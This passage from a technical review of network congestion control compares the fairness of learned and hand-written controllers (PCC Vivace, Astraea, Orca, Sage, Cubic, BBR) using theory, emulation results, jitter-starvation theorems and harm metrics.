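The utility that led to 44 percent loss, throughput minus lost packets, is the same formula with c = 2. Senders using it tolerate 50 percent random loss, and putting p = 0.5 and n = 10 into the equation again gives 44 percent. Measurements with many flows also showed the trade-off. Vivace without its latency term lost about 5 percent of its packets, Allegro 9 percent and BBR 14 percent.

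### What the fairness proofs assume

All these results are for a single bottleneck, where every sender loses the same fraction of its packets and so has the same equilibrium condition. A flow that crosses three congested links loses packets at all three, and the theorems don't cover how it shares capacity with flows that cross only one. Gilad, Rozen-Schiff and colleagues (2020) extended this kind of learning to senders that use several paths at once, and analysed convergence and fairness for that case.

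Differences in RTT matter less to the equilibrium than they do with Reno or Cubic. The utilities depend on rates, losses and how fast the RTT grows, but not on its length, and the delay in a shared queue grows equally fast for all the flows in it. Convergence to that equilibrium is harder to guarantee, however. Allegro's proof ignores measurement delay and assumes that all senders update at the same moment, each comparing two rates as if only its own rate were changing. On a real link, a flow with an RTT of 10 milliseconds completes about ten tests while a flow with an RTT of 100 milliseconds completes one, and each flow's tests disturb the other's. Dong and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for senders that update at different times.

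The proofs also cover simpler programs than those used in practice. Dong (2017), in *Consistent High Performance and Flexible Congestion Control Architecture*, says that the equilibrium result for PCC rests on "a theoretically simplified rate control algorithm". For Vivace, the theory requires steps that start very large and shrink towards zero. A real sender that followed it would at first jump between 1 and 500 Mbps within milliseconds, and later react too slowly when capacity became free. Vivace therefore starts with small steps and enlarges them as long as its rate keeps moving in the same direction.

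For independently built senders, the most important assumption is that they all have the same utility. Later designs deliberately drop it. *PCC Proteus* (Meng, Rozen Schiff and colleagues, 2020) lets each application choose a utility, including one for "scavenger" traffic that is meant to give way to everything else. An overnight backup can then leave capacity for a video call. Equal shares are no longer the aim in such a system. *Hercules* (2024) describes another protocol for senders with different requirements and notes that fairness becomes harder to define.

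### When one sender lowers its penalty

Vivace's theory covers one case of unequal utilities exactly. Suppose each sender i uses

x − cᵢ × x × (1/(1 − L) − 1)

The term in brackets is the number of packets lost for each packet delivered. Dong and colleagues prove that an operator can divide the capacity C into any shares xᵢ that add up to C by setting each coefficient cᵢ to C/xᵢ. For shares of 70 and 30 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link, the coefficients are 1.43 and 3.33. For equal shares, both are 2.

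The theorem has an operator choosing all the coefficients together. If each sender's designer chooses separately, the coefficients need not fit the capacity. The outcome for that case is not in the paper, but it can be derived from the published utility. On an overloaded link, the term in brackets equals S/C − 1. Setting the slope of the utility to zero gives each sender's rate:

xᵢ = C(1 + 1/cᵢ) − S

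For two senders, the rates add up to S = C(2 + 1/c₁ + 1/c₂)/3. With both coefficients at 2, the total is 100 Mbps, each sender gets 50 and the link drops no packets. If the first designer lowers its coefficient to 4/3, the total rises to 108.3 Mbps, with the first sender transmitting 66.7 and the second 41.7. Both lose 7.7 percent of their packets, so the first receives 61.5 Mbps and the second 38.5.

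| Coefficients | Received (Mbps) | Loss | Utility measured with a coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 50 and 50 | 0% | 50 and 50 |
| 4/3 and 2 | 61.5 and 38.5 | 7.7% | 55.6 and 34.7 |
| 4/3 and 4/3 | 50 and 50 | 14.3% | 38.9 and 38.9 |

The last column assumes that both designers care about loss as much as a coefficient of 2 implies, whatever coefficient they program. Even then, lowering the programmed coefficient improves a designer's result, from 50 to 55.6 if the other stays at 2, and from 34.7 to 38.9 if the other has already lowered its own. Once both have lowered it, they share equally again, but with 14.3 percent loss, and both are worse off than at the start, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If one designer goes further, to 0.5, while the other stays at 2, the first sender puts 150 Mbps into the link and the second stops sending. A third of the packets are lost,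 and the first sender gets the whole 100 Mbps.

Vivace wouldn't find this strategy by testing rates. If both senders were at 50 Mbps and one with a coefficient of 2 tried 66.7, it would score 44.4 as long as the other stayed at 50, so it would go back. The higher rate improves its score only after the other sender has slowed down. Vivace has a formal guarantee called *no regret*, which means that over time a sender does at least as well as it would have done with the best fixed rate in hindsight. But Dong and colleagues point out that this comparison takes the network's actual history as given. It ignores how conditions, including other senders' reactions, would have changed if the sender had behaved differently. A designer who compared coefficients over long runs would discover the advantage, and a policy trained beside Vivace with enough weight on later rewards might too.

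Researchers studied the same kind of temptation long before learned controllers existed. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues analysed a game in which each TCP flow adjusts its own congestion control to maximise its throughput. The equilibria were reasonably efficient with Reno's loss recovery and simple queues, but very inefficient with newer variants such as TCP SACK, in which the receiver reports exactly which packets are missing. A flow that recovers easily from losses is penalised less for causing them, much like a Vivace sender with a low coefficient.

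*Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems* concludes that the equilibrium for TCP SACK is for everyone to turn congestion control off, which would probably make the network collapse. In its model, a sender's share of the capacity is a/(A + a), where a is its own aggressiveness and A is the total for everyone else. This share keeps rising with a, so a sender always gains by being more aggressive. The paper suggests that users may not have turned congestion control off because they ignore small gains. With 99 others at an aggressiveness of 1 on a 100 Mbps link, doubling one's own from 1 to 2 brings an extra 0.98 Mbps, which few people would reconfigure a computer for. Indifference to small gains is less reassuring when software does the tuning, because an automatic search can pick them up with almost no effort. The choice between Cubic and BBR is also a game of this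 kind, but with only two options.

### Learners that never settle

PCC's theorems describe senders that converge. Other independent learners may keep changing their behaviour indefinitely, and the result can be better for the group than the equilibrium. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 agents that choose routes instead of sending rates. In *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning, each agent keeps an estimate of how good each option is. The agents take the route with the best estimate, but pick one at random in 1 percent of steps. After each trip, an agent moves its estimate for the route it took some fraction of the way towards the result, and that fraction is called the *learning rate*. At a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate averages over roughly the last hundred trips on a route, while at 1 the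 estimate reflects only the last one.

The agents travel through the network from the Braess paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. Two links always take a time of 1, and two variable links take a time equal to the fraction of agents using them. The routes "up" and "down" each use one link of each kind, while "cross" uses both variable links and a free shortcut between them. If half the agents go up and half go down, every trip takes 1.5. But a single agent that switches to cross takes only 1.01, so the others have reason to follow. When all of them cross, every trip takes 2. An agent that went back to up or down would still take 2, so none gains by switching, and this is the Nash equilibrium.

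Carissimo and colleagues ran each setting 40 times for 100,000 steps. Travel times repeatedly dropped suddenly towards the optimum of 1.5 and rose slowly back to the equilibrium of 2, without settling at either, so the average over the run was below 2. The average was lowest with learning rates of about 0.6 to 0.8. The cycles occurred because an agent updates its estimate only for the route it has just taken and may act on old estimates of the other two. When the agents received results for all three routes and learned from them equally fast, the cycles disappeared and average travel times got worse.

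No agent in these runs agreed to cooperate, but all of them had the same learning rate. Carissimo and colleagues found no shared rate that separate designers would all keep if each were free to change its own. If the whole population learns at a rate of 0.6, a single agent does best with a rate of about 0.01, because fast learners keep changing routes and a slow learner averages out the noise. If everyone else learns at less than 0.05, conditions are steadier and a fast learner gains by reacting sooner. Carissimo and colleagues expect a mixture of fast and slow learners, with "little to no cooperation beyond Nash". An agent also always gains by using the results of routes it didn't take, even though the group does worse when all agents have them.

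### Fast and slow learners

In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) gave two groups of agents different learning rates. They placed 200 Q-learners in a version of the Braess network with two starting points, 100 agents at each. The average learning rate was always 0.2, but one group's rate was at most five times the other's (about 0.33 and 0.07). They repeated each 10,000-step run 40 times.

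Without the shortcut, the equilibrium and the optimum are the same, with a total travel time of 300. The shortcut raises the equilibrium to 400 and leaves the optimum at 300. When both groups learned at the same rate, the total ended up between 300 and 400, and the difference between the groups fluctuated around zero. With unequal rates, the faster-learning group had shorter travel times throughout training, and the gap was widest when it learned five times as fast as the other group. The total travel time was about the same as with equal rates, so the total alone would not have revealed the inequality.

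They also modelled the Amsterdam metro, with travellers from the west and east of the city heading for the central station. At equilibrium, each new line would lower the total cost, from 9,700 before 2018 to 7,349 with the present North–South line and 6,648 with a hypothetical further link. The gap in average cost between the two groups would also shrink, from 27 to 13.75 and then to 4.52. Q-learners didn't always reach this equilibrium. On the present network, when the eastern group learned faster, the western group ended up with longer travel times than at equilibrium. With the further link, some of the unequal learning rates kept the whole system from reaching equilibrium.

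The two studies' results seem to conflict. Carissimo and colleagues found that a lone slow learner gains among fast ones, while Michailidis and colleagues found that the faster group does better. Differences in set-up could explain this. The first team changed one agent in a hundred and kept random exploration going, so there was always noise for a slow learner to average out. The second team changed half the population and reduced exploration over time, which may reward agents that find the good routes before everyone's choices settle. Neither team tested this explanation.

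Both also simplify the problem more than the PCC papers do. The agents choose among two or three routes, learn the cost immediately and have no queues or packet losses to interpret. The results therefore don't predict how two learned controllers would divide a link. But they cast doubt on the claim that PCC senders move toward the same equal shares even if their step sizes and adjustment rules differ. That claim by Dong and colleagues assumes that the senders share a utility function and converge. If learners keep cycling, or stop exploring before they reach the equilibrium, a difference in learning speed alone can determine which one gets more.

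## Learned controllers competing with their own kind

The PCC theorems predict that senders with the same utility end up with equal shares. No comparable theorems exist for trained policies, so how they share capacity has to be measured. Mazilu and colleagues tested three trained policies (Orca, Sage and Astraea) and ran the same tests on PCC Vivace, Cubic and the third version of BBR (BBRv3).

Astraea is the only one of the three policies that was trained alongside copies of itself and rewarded partly for sharing capacity equally with them. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained it with two to five flows at a time, on links of 40 to 160 Mbps with base round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds.

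### Two flows with equal round-trip times

Mazilu and colleagues emulated their networks on one computer, where real protocol software sent packets over virtual links with a set speed and delay. They used the trained models that the original designers had published. Buffers held 0.2, 1 or 4 times the bandwidth-delay product. The experiments took 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows, with five runs of every setting.

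In the basic test, one flow starts on an empty link and a copy joins it a quarter of the way through. A run lasts 2,000 base RTTs, and only the last 500 count, which leaves the flows 1,000 RTTs to converge. At a base RTT of 80 milliseconds, the second flow joins after 40 seconds and the measurement covers the last 40 seconds of 160. The result is a goodput ratio, the slower flow's useful throughput divided by the faster one's. On a 100 Mbps link, with both flows at the same base RTT of between 20 and 200 milliseconds, the outcomes were:

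| | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Less fair than Cubic | Ratio below 0.5 throughout | Fairer than Cubic at some RTTs only |
| Sage | Less fair at several RTTs, runs differ widely | Fair | Fair |
| Astraea | Fair up to 140 ms, less so above | Fair up to 140 ms, less so above | Fair up to 140 ms, less so above |
| Vivace | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Cubic | Fair | Fair | Less fair |
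| BBRv3 | Fair | Fair | Substantially unfair |

Orca did worst with the middle buffer size, where one flow always got more than twice as much as the other. Its designers had argued that Cubic's rules and the power-based reward would make it fair, but Mazilu and colleagues say their results call that into question. In the runs at 80 milliseconds, the two congestion windows oscillated around an unequal split instead of slowly converging. Mazilu and colleagues attribute the noise in the windows to the policy's coarse corrections of Cubic's window, but that doesn't explain why the split stays unequal.

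Sage shared capacity well but slowly. With a buffer of 1 BDP and an RTT of 80 milliseconds, it didn't reach an equal split until 110 seconds into the run. It did worse with a buffer of 0.2 BDP, probably because that is smaller than any buffer in its training, according to Mazilu and colleagues. Astraea was the steadiest of the three controllers. At an RTT of 80 milliseconds, the congestion windows of its two flows differed by about 50 packets, where an equal split of the BDP gives each flow about 330.

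The hand-written protocols had trouble with deep buffers. Cubic flows converge through losses, but a buffer of 4 BDP takes so long to fill that losses become rare. For BBRv3, small variations in the second flow's start time changed the result. If the second flow started just after the first had finished measuring its base RTT, it couldn't get much bandwidth at first, left its start-up phase too early and kept a low estimate of the available bandwidth.

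Mazilu and colleagues are careful about such explanations when the controller is a neural network. An observer can see patterns in a trained policy's behaviour and suggest plausible reasons for them, but can't find the reasons by inspecting the policy, as one can with Cubic's formula.

### Unequal round-trip times

Mazilu and colleagues next fixed the first flow's base RTT at 20 milliseconds and varied the second's from 20 to 200. Vivace had been fair when the RTTs were equal, but when they differed it was unfair at every buffer size, and the flow with the shorter RTT dominated. The researchers think that flow probably dominated because it adjusts its rate more often, as Vivace's monitor interval is one RTT. Equal rates are still the equilibrium in theory, but the flows didn't reach it in these runs.

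Astraea's flows got nearly equal shares at all RTTs and buffer sizes, even when the second flow's RTT was beyond the training range. Its policy acts at fixed time intervals regardless of RTT, and the fairness term in its reward doesn't depend on RTT either. Sage was fairer than Cubic at the lower RTTs but less fair above 100 milliseconds. None of the recordings it learned from contained flows with different RTTs, and the recorded protocols have no rules for that case. Orca was fairer than Cubic with the smallest buffer once the second flow's RTT reached 60 milliseconds. It was very unfair with the two larger buffers, and became more so as the difference between the RTTs grew.

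Cubic favours the flow with the shorter RTT, most clearly when the buffer is small. BBRv3 had the opposite bias. With a buffer of 1 BDP, the flow with the longer RTT kept more data in flight and starved the other. A very small buffer prevented this because it had no room for the extra data.

The Sussex results for Vivace conflict with those of Liao and colleagues, who ran five flows with RTTs from 40 to 200 milliseconds on a 100 Mbps link. In their test, Vivace was about as fair as Astraea, and Astraea gave some advantage to flows with short RTTs, which get faster feedback from the network. Differences in RTT range and buffer size may matter. Their longest RTT was five times the shortest, compared with up to ten times in the Sussex test, and their buffer held 2.5 megabytes, compared with at most 1 megabyte. Neither team investigated the discrepancy.

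Mbrice and Liu cite a similar result for learned controllers on Wi-Fi, where flows with short RTTs crowded out the others. They attribute this to the short-RTT flows accumulating more reward per second. That can't be the direct cause if the policy stopped learning before deployment. The number of adjustments per second is a more plausible cause.

### Three bottlenecks in a row

Mazilu and colleagues also built the network of three 100 Mbps links on which proportional fairness gives the long flow 25 Mbps and each short flow 75 Mbps. The three short flows started together, and the long flow joined 500 RTTs later. The ratio of the long flow's goodput to the fastest short flow's is 0.33 under a proportionally fair split and 1 under a max-min fair one.

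Cubic and BBRv3 had ratios close to 0.33. Astraea did too for RTTs within its training range, though its training never included several bottlenecks. Orca's long flow got less than its proportionally fair share with the two smaller buffers. With the largest buffer, its ratio was near 1 at short RTTs and near 0.33 at long ones. Sage tended towards max-min fairness, and its long flow took more than any of the short ones with the two larger buffers and RTTs of 20 to 60 milliseconds. Vivace's short flows dominated at every setting. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to the delay from three queues, which has the same effect as a longer base RTT.

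Liao and colleagues report near max-min fairness for Astraea on two links. In their network, one group of flows crossed a 100 Mbps link, and two further flows crossed both that link and a 20 Mbps link that no other flows used. The result is also consistent with proportional fairness, because both definitions give the same rates in this network. With four flows in the first group, for example, each of the four gets 20 Mbps and each of the two long flows gets 10 Mbps.

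### Outside the training range

When Mazilu and colleagues fixed the RTT at 40 milliseconds and varied the capacity instead, Astraea was the fairest controller within its training range and less fair outside it. (They give that range as 40 to 100 Mbps, while Liao and colleagues list 40 to 160 Mbps.) Vivace, which has no training range, was unfair on slow links, and its results there varied a lot from run to run. Mazilu and colleagues believe its rate tests are too noisy at low speeds.

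The effect of leaving the training range was clearest with four flows that started 25 seconds apart. At a base RTT of 20 milliseconds, Astraea's flows settled quickly and with little variation between runs, though not all at equal shares. At 200 milliseconds, they again settled quickly, but the first flow kept far more capacity than the later ones. Outside its training range, Astraea could still use the link but no longer shared it fairly. A designer who tests a policy on unfamiliar networks with only one flow would miss this unfairness.

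Sage was also outside its range at 200 milliseconds, but it did better. Its goodput curves resembled those of Cubic, which it had learned from. Some Orca flows got almost no bandwidth.

Liao and colleagues describe Astraea more favourably. In their tests with two to eight flows, on links of 20 to 200 Mbps and RTTs of 30 to 200 milliseconds, the average Jain's index was above 0.95 in every setting. The measure may explain part of the gap, since two flows that split a link 62 to 38 score 0.95. Mazilu and colleagues suspect a more serious problem, because the configuration files published with Astraea switch on fair queueing at the emulated links, which makes almost any controllers look fair. They can't be certain that the published experiments used this setting.

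How fairly Aurora flows share capacity can depend on the link. Copies of Mbrice and Liu's rebuilt version shared reasonably well in simulation. But when Liao and colleagues ran several Aurora flows on an 80 Mbps link, far faster than those in its original training, with a base RTT of 60 milliseconds and a buffer of 8 BDP, one flow left the others with no capacity.

A policy can also face conditions outside its training when the network changes during a run. Mazilu and colleagues ran a single flow for 300 seconds and picked a new capacity (1 to 100 Mbps) and base RTT (20 to 200 milliseconds) every ten seconds. Over 50 such runs, Cubic made the best use of the link, Astraea achieved less than half of the optimum and Sage did worst. The base RTT had never changed during any of Astraea's training runs. Astraea compares each measurement with the lowest RTT so far, so when the path became longer,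 it slowed down as if a queue had formed.

### Why steady controllers can starve a flow

The same confusion can arise on a path that doesn't change. Wi-Fi hardware often collects acknowledgements and sends them in batches, which can add tens of milliseconds to the RTT. The operating system can add a few more before it runs the sending program. This *jitter* is unrelated to the queue at the bottleneck, but it appears in the same measurement. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan (2022) proved in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* that jitter can lead to extreme inequality between two flows that run the same controller.

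The argument is easiest to follow with Vegas, an older hand-written protocol that tries to keep a fixed number of its packets in the queue, say four. Four packets take 0.5 milliseconds to pass through a 96 Mbps link and 0.05 milliseconds through a 960 Mbps link, so a Vegas flow settles at 96 Mbps if it measures a queueing delay of 0.5 milliseconds and at 960 Mbps if it measures 0.05.

Suppose two Vegas flows share a 1,056 Mbps link with a queueing delay of 0.05 milliseconds. Both have the correct base RTT, but jitter delays the first flow's acknowledgements by another 0.45 milliseconds. The first flow therefore measures a queueing delay of 0.5 milliseconds and sends at 96 Mbps, while the second measures 0.05 milliseconds and sends at 960 Mbps. Together they exactly fill the link, so the queue stays the same length and neither flow changes its rate. Each measures what it would if it were alone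 on a slower link. The 0.45-millisecond error therefore keeps their rates at a ratio of ten to one.

The theorem generalises this to any controller that settles into a narrow range of delays. Let δ be the width of that range on a path without jitter. If jitter can exceed 2δ, then for any ratio there is a network on which the throughputs of two copies of the controller differ by at least that ratio. The proof assumes that the controller always reacts the same way to the same measurements, and that it uses at least a fixed fraction of any link's capacity when running alone. This fraction can be as small as 1 percent.

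A controller has to fit an unlimited range of link speeds into a limited range of delays, so some pair of very different speeds must produce nearly the same delay. In their proof, Arun and colleagues take such a pair, give a shared link the combined speed of the two, and use jitter to give each flow the delays it would have measured on its own link. Each flow then sends at the rate it would have used there, so one gets far less capacity than the other. A controller can therefore have at most two of three properties: high throughput, a small and steady delay, and protection from starvation.

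This proves that a bad network exists, but not that such networks are common. Arun and colleagues therefore also tested several controllers by running two flows of each on an emulated 120 Mbps link, with one small difference between the flows. Copa, in the first row, is another hand-written protocol that reacts to delay.

| Controller | Difference between the two flows | Throughput (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
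| Copa | One flow measured a single RTT of 59 ms on a 60 ms path | 8.8 and 95 |
| BBR | Base RTTs of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 and 107 |
| PCC Vivace | One flow received acknowledgements only at multiples of 60 ms | 9.9 and 99.4 |
| PCC Allegro | One flow had 2 percent random loss | 10.3 and 99.1 |

The two PCC versions are learned controllers by the definition used here, so learning doesn't remove the problem. On a 60-millisecond path, Vivace's delay varies by at most 3 milliseconds once it has settled, so by the theorem any jitter above 6 milliseconds is enough to cause the problem. Arun and colleagues needed 60 milliseconds of jitter to show it because their emulator added several milliseconds of noise to both flows.

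Allegro reacts to loss rather than delay, but fails for a similar reason. It should tolerate up to 5 percent loss, and a lone flow with 2 percent random loss used the whole link. Two flows that both had 2 percent loss shared the link fairly. Sharing was unfair only when one flow had the loss and the other didn't.

Cubic and Reno share capacity more fairly under jitter than delay-based designs do because their sending rates never settle. When Arun and colleagues delayed one flow's acknowledgements so that they arrived in groups of up to four packets, that flow got about a third of the other's throughput, but it did not starve. A fast Cubic flow eventually fills the buffer and has to cut its window, which gives the slower flow time to grow. The large swings in delay that delay-based designs try to remove therefore limit the unfairness. *FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) describes the first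 controller with a proven limit on unfairness under jitter. Its flows use the congestion signal only to work out how many of them share the link, and estimate the capacity separately.

### What Astraea learned about delay

The theorem doesn't strictly cover a policy like Astraea. A neural network with fixed weights reacts the same way to the same inputs, but the proof also needs link speeds without an upper limit, and a policy trained on links of 40 to 160 Mbps may not be able to use much faster ones. Over a limited range of speeds, the result depends on how much the delay the policy maintains differs from one link speed to another.

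Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2025), in *Contracts*, examined Astraea's neural network without running it on a link. They fed it combinations of capacity and delay and recorded the delay at which it would leave its window unchanged. This gave them what they call a *contract*, a fixed relation between a congestion signal and the rate at which a flow settles. Flows in the same queue measure the same delay, so if each rate corresponds to a different delay, the flows can all stop adjusting only when their rates are equal. Nobody programmed such a relation into Astraea, so it must have emerged from training with several flows.

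Astraea learned to lower its sending rate roughly linearly as queueing delay grows, until the rate reaches zero. Suppose the rate falls from 120 Mbps with an empty queue to zero at 40 milliseconds of delay, or 3 Mbps for every millisecond. An error of 1 millisecond in measuring the delay then changes the rate of a flow with a 60 Mbps share by 5 percent. If the flow's share is only 2.5 Mbps, the same 3 Mbps change exceeds its entire rate, and the flow can stop. When Agarwal and colleagues ran four Astraea flows on a 10 Mbps link with an RTT of 30 milliseconds, ordinary emulator noise was enough to starve some of them.

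That link was far slower than any in Astraea's training, so this is again a failure outside the training range. Agarwal and colleagues consider it avoidable, unlike the starvation in the 2022 theorem. A curve that approaches zero without reaching it, such as a rate proportional to 1/delay, would prevent this starvation but lengthen queues when shares are small. They also predict that a flow crossing several congested links can starve, because it measures the sum of the queueing delays, which can exceed the delay at which the line reaches zero. In the Sussex test with three links, Astraea showed no such starvation within its training range, though the 100 Mbps links and small number of flows may have kept delays well below that point.

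Other learned controllers showed no such relation. Agarwal and colleagues ran 15 protocols from a public test collection, with two to eight flows each, on links of 24, 48 and 96 Mbps. Seven were unfair to their own kind, with flows that measured similar signals but sent at different rates. These included Allegro, Vivace, a version of Remy, and Indigo, a neural network trained by imitation. Vivace did show a regular relation on the 96 Mbps link alone, which agrees with the Sussex finding that it shares well on fast links and badly on slow ones. Remy's result is more surprising because its designers scored it on how well copies of it shared a link. The tests may have gone beyond the networks Remy's designers had in mind, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the unfair controllers might be fair in a narrower range of conditions.

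Some evidence, however, favours learned controllers. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to falsify the lowest RTT that a controller had measured, by up to 50 percent either way. Link utilisation fell by 8 percent for Orca and 3 percent for Canopy, a related design whose training includes formal verification, compared with 15 percent for BBR and 10 percent for Vegas. The learned controllers also coped better when the adversary varied the link's capacity. But Chen and colleagues measured utilisation and queueing delay, not how flows share the link. A controller that uses the whole link when alone can still get very little when competing with a copy of itself, as happened with Allegro.

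### Controllers trained apart

In all these experiments, the flows of one "kind" ran identical software with identical weights. That setup matches a company that installs one model on all its servers, but it provides little evidence about what happens when several organisations each train their own. Mazilu and colleagues pair each controller only with itself or with Cubic, and none of the other studies described here puts two differently trained controllers on the same link. In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), a large language model sets the congestion windows of three senders, but all three use the same system. With the more limited of the paper's two designs, the senders' rates kept overshooting and dropping without clear convergence, though their long-term averages were close.

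Liao and colleagues warn that if every computer kept training its own copy of Astraea, the copies would grow apart and fairness between them could become unpredictable. To avoid this, they train one model in advance and distribute it to all senders.

A small calculation shows what could go wrong. Take two controllers that have each learned a straight-line relation between queueing delay d (in milliseconds) and rate. Controller A settles at 120 − 3d Mbps and controller B at 120 − 6d. Two copies of A share a 100 Mbps link equally, with a delay of 23 milliseconds, and two copies of B share it equally with a delay of 12. When A meets B, both measure the same delay, and their rates add up to 100 Mbps at 15.6 milliseconds:

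| Link capacity | Two copies of A | Two copies of B | A beside B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbps | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 73 and 27 |
| 80 Mbps | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 67 and 13 |
| 50 Mbps | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 50 and 0 |

On the slowest link, A by itself keeps the delay above 20 milliseconds, and at that delay B sends nothing. Each controller would pass every test against copies of itself, so the designers would have no warning of this. The two controllers differ only in how much delay they tolerate, and two training runs with slightly different rewards could easily produce that difference.

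Agarwal and colleagues say that their theory can't predict how different controllers share capacity, and that protocols with different contracts sometimes share it fairly. Copa, for example, imitates Reno when it detects a Reno flow. Arun and colleagues have one theorem that allows competing controllers to differ. They prove that any predictable controller that uses links efficiently and keeps delay bounded can starve, even if its delay swings widely. But the theorem assumes an adversary that can change the link's capacity at will, and they concede that this adversary may be too powerful to be realistic.

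Experiments could settle much of this. The most direct one would train the same design several times from different random starting points and let the resulting policies compete. If they share equally, independent training is harmless in itself, and only differences in design or reward matter. A second experiment would pair existing controllers with each other and compare the results with how each controller behaves alone and against its own copies. Orca's unfairness to another controller means little if Orca is equally unfair to itself. Each pair should be tested in both starting orders, because a flow that joins late may never measure the true base RTT. The tests should begin in conditions that both controllers were trained for, on a bottleneck that has been checked to make sure it doesn't use fair queueing.

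The main practical obstacle to a mixed test is that Sage needs its own version of Linux, so the test would need separate machines connected through one bottleneck. Running time is a smaller obstacle. Testing all six pairings of Orca, Sage, Astraea and Vivace with three buffer sizes, ten RTTs from 20 to 200 milliseconds, both starting orders and five repetitions would require 1,800 runs. At 2,000 RTTs each, they would take about 110 hours, roughly a quarter as long as the Sussex experiments.

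## Learned controllers beside Cubic and BBR

A learned controller released on the internet today would compete mostly with Cubic and BBR rather than with copies of itself. The users of those older protocols have no say in its release. It therefore matters which side loses capacity and how much, but Jain's index gives the same score whichever side loses.

### Harm and relative harm

Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, proposed measuring *harm* instead, which is the fraction of its performance alone that a flow loses when a competitor is present:

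harm = (performance alone − performance beside the competitor) / performance alone

In their example, a video call drops from 15 to 10 Mbps when someone else in the home starts a large file transfer. The harm is (15 − 10)/15, or 0.33. For latency, where lower is better, the formula divides the increase by the new value, so a rise from 40 to 50 milliseconds is a harm of 0.2.

The baseline is the older flow's performance when it runs alone, so the older protocol's own limits don't count as harm caused by the newcomer. If a Reno flow can't use more than a tenth of a very fast link, a newcomer that takes the other nine tenths does it no harm.

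The 2019 paper suggests using this measure to decide whether a new controller is acceptable to deploy. It is acceptable if it harms the older flows about as much as they harm each other, or less. When two Cubic flows share a link equally, each causes the other a harm of 0.5, so a new controller competing with one Cubic flow may take half the link.

Raw harm is hard to compare between tests with different numbers of flows. A newcomer that joins three flows and shares perfectly causes a harm of 0.25, while one that joins two flows causes 0.33. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, therefore subtract the harm that equal sharing would have caused:

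relative harm = harm − new flows / (new flows + old flows)

Zero means the old flows got what equal sharing would have given them. A positive value means they got less, and a negative value means they got more.

Two of their test runs show why this is more useful than Jain's index. In both, three flows of the original BBR competed with one Cubic flow, and the buffer was 1.5 BDP. The throughputs below are calculated from the published scores, assuming that a lone Cubic flow fills the link. They are approximate because the scores are rounded.

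| | 100 Mbps, RTT 320 ms | 50 Mbps, RTT 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Relative harm to Cubic | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harm to Cubic | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Cubic flow | 45 Mbps | 2.5 Mbps |
| Average BBR flow | 18 Mbps | 16 Mbps |

On the first link the Cubic flow had nearly twice an equal share, and on the second it had a fifth of one.

Relative harm can also mislead, because its maximum depends on the mix of flows. A completely starved flow has a harm of 1, so relative harm can't exceed 0.25 with one Cubic flow and three newcomers. The score of 0.2 on the second link looks mild but is close to that maximum. With five Cubic flows and one newcomer, the maximum is 0.83.

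Flows that last only a few seconds need a different baseline, since they may end before the shares settle. For these, Ware and colleagues run one Cubic flow for two minutes, start several short flows after 85 seconds and stop them 10 seconds later. They then subtract the harm that short Cubic flows do in the same test. On a 25 Mbps link, three short flows of the original BBR reduced the data the long flow received in the measurement period by 53 percent. Three short Cubic flows reduced it by 26 percent, so the relative harm was 0.27. The harm can also continue after the short flows stop. On a 175 Mbps link, the long flow took about 15 seconds longer to recover from four short BBRv3 flows than from four short Cubic flows.

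### When to start measuring

Two different protocols can take a minute or more to settle into a stable division of the link, and an average that includes this period may be misleading. Defining when they have settled is hard. The Vivace paper counts flows as converged once all are within 25 percent of an equal share, but the most unfair runs never meet that criterion. Requiring constant rates doesn't work either, because the rates of Cubic and BBR flows can oscillate for as long as they compete.

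Ware and colleagues look for the moment when the size of the swings stops changing. Their detector, PACE, works on one flow at a time:

1. It computes the flow's throughput for every second, and then the standard deviation of these values over a sliding window, typically of about a minute.
2. It finds the point that best divides the series of standard deviations into two parts with different means.
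3. If the two means are nearly equal, it takes that point as settled. Otherwise it discards everything before the point and repeats the search on the rest.

In one run, the standard deviation for a BBRv3 flow averaged 11.26 in the first 40 seconds and 6.51 after that, so PACE discarded the first 40 seconds. Two rounds later it stopped at 70 seconds, compared with the 65 seconds the researchers had picked by eye. They labelled 100 runs by hand this way, and in over 80 percent of cases the average throughput after PACE's point was within 10 percent of the average after theirs.

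The choice of measurement period can change the conclusion. On a 200 Mbps link with a 160 ms RTT and a 0.75 BDP buffer, one Cubic flow competed with two BBRv3 flows. Over the full three minutes, the Cubic flow averaged 22.68 Mbps, about a third of its equal share of 67 Mbps. After the flows had settled, it got only 4.16 Mbps, or 6 percent of an equal share. Someone who saw only the three-minute average might conclude that BBRv3 had largely fixed the original version's tendency to starve Cubic.

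Ignoring the first minute achieves most of that correction without a sophisticated detector, giving 4.80 Mbps. Across nearly 32,000 flows, PACE and the one-minute rule differed by at least 10 percent for 17 percent of flows and by at least 50 percent for only 0.5 percent. PACE is more useful for flows that settle late and for recognising runs that never settle, such as those with two Cubic and three BBRv3 flows on the same 200 Mbps link.

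Measuring for longer can also make a newcomer appear more or less harmful to competing flows. When two Cubic flows shared a 60 Mbps link and a deep buffer with two flows of the original BBR, Cubic dominated early on, and the relative harm over the whole run was −0.18. After about 100 seconds the shares were nearly equal, with a relative harm of −0.07.

### Searching for harmful networks

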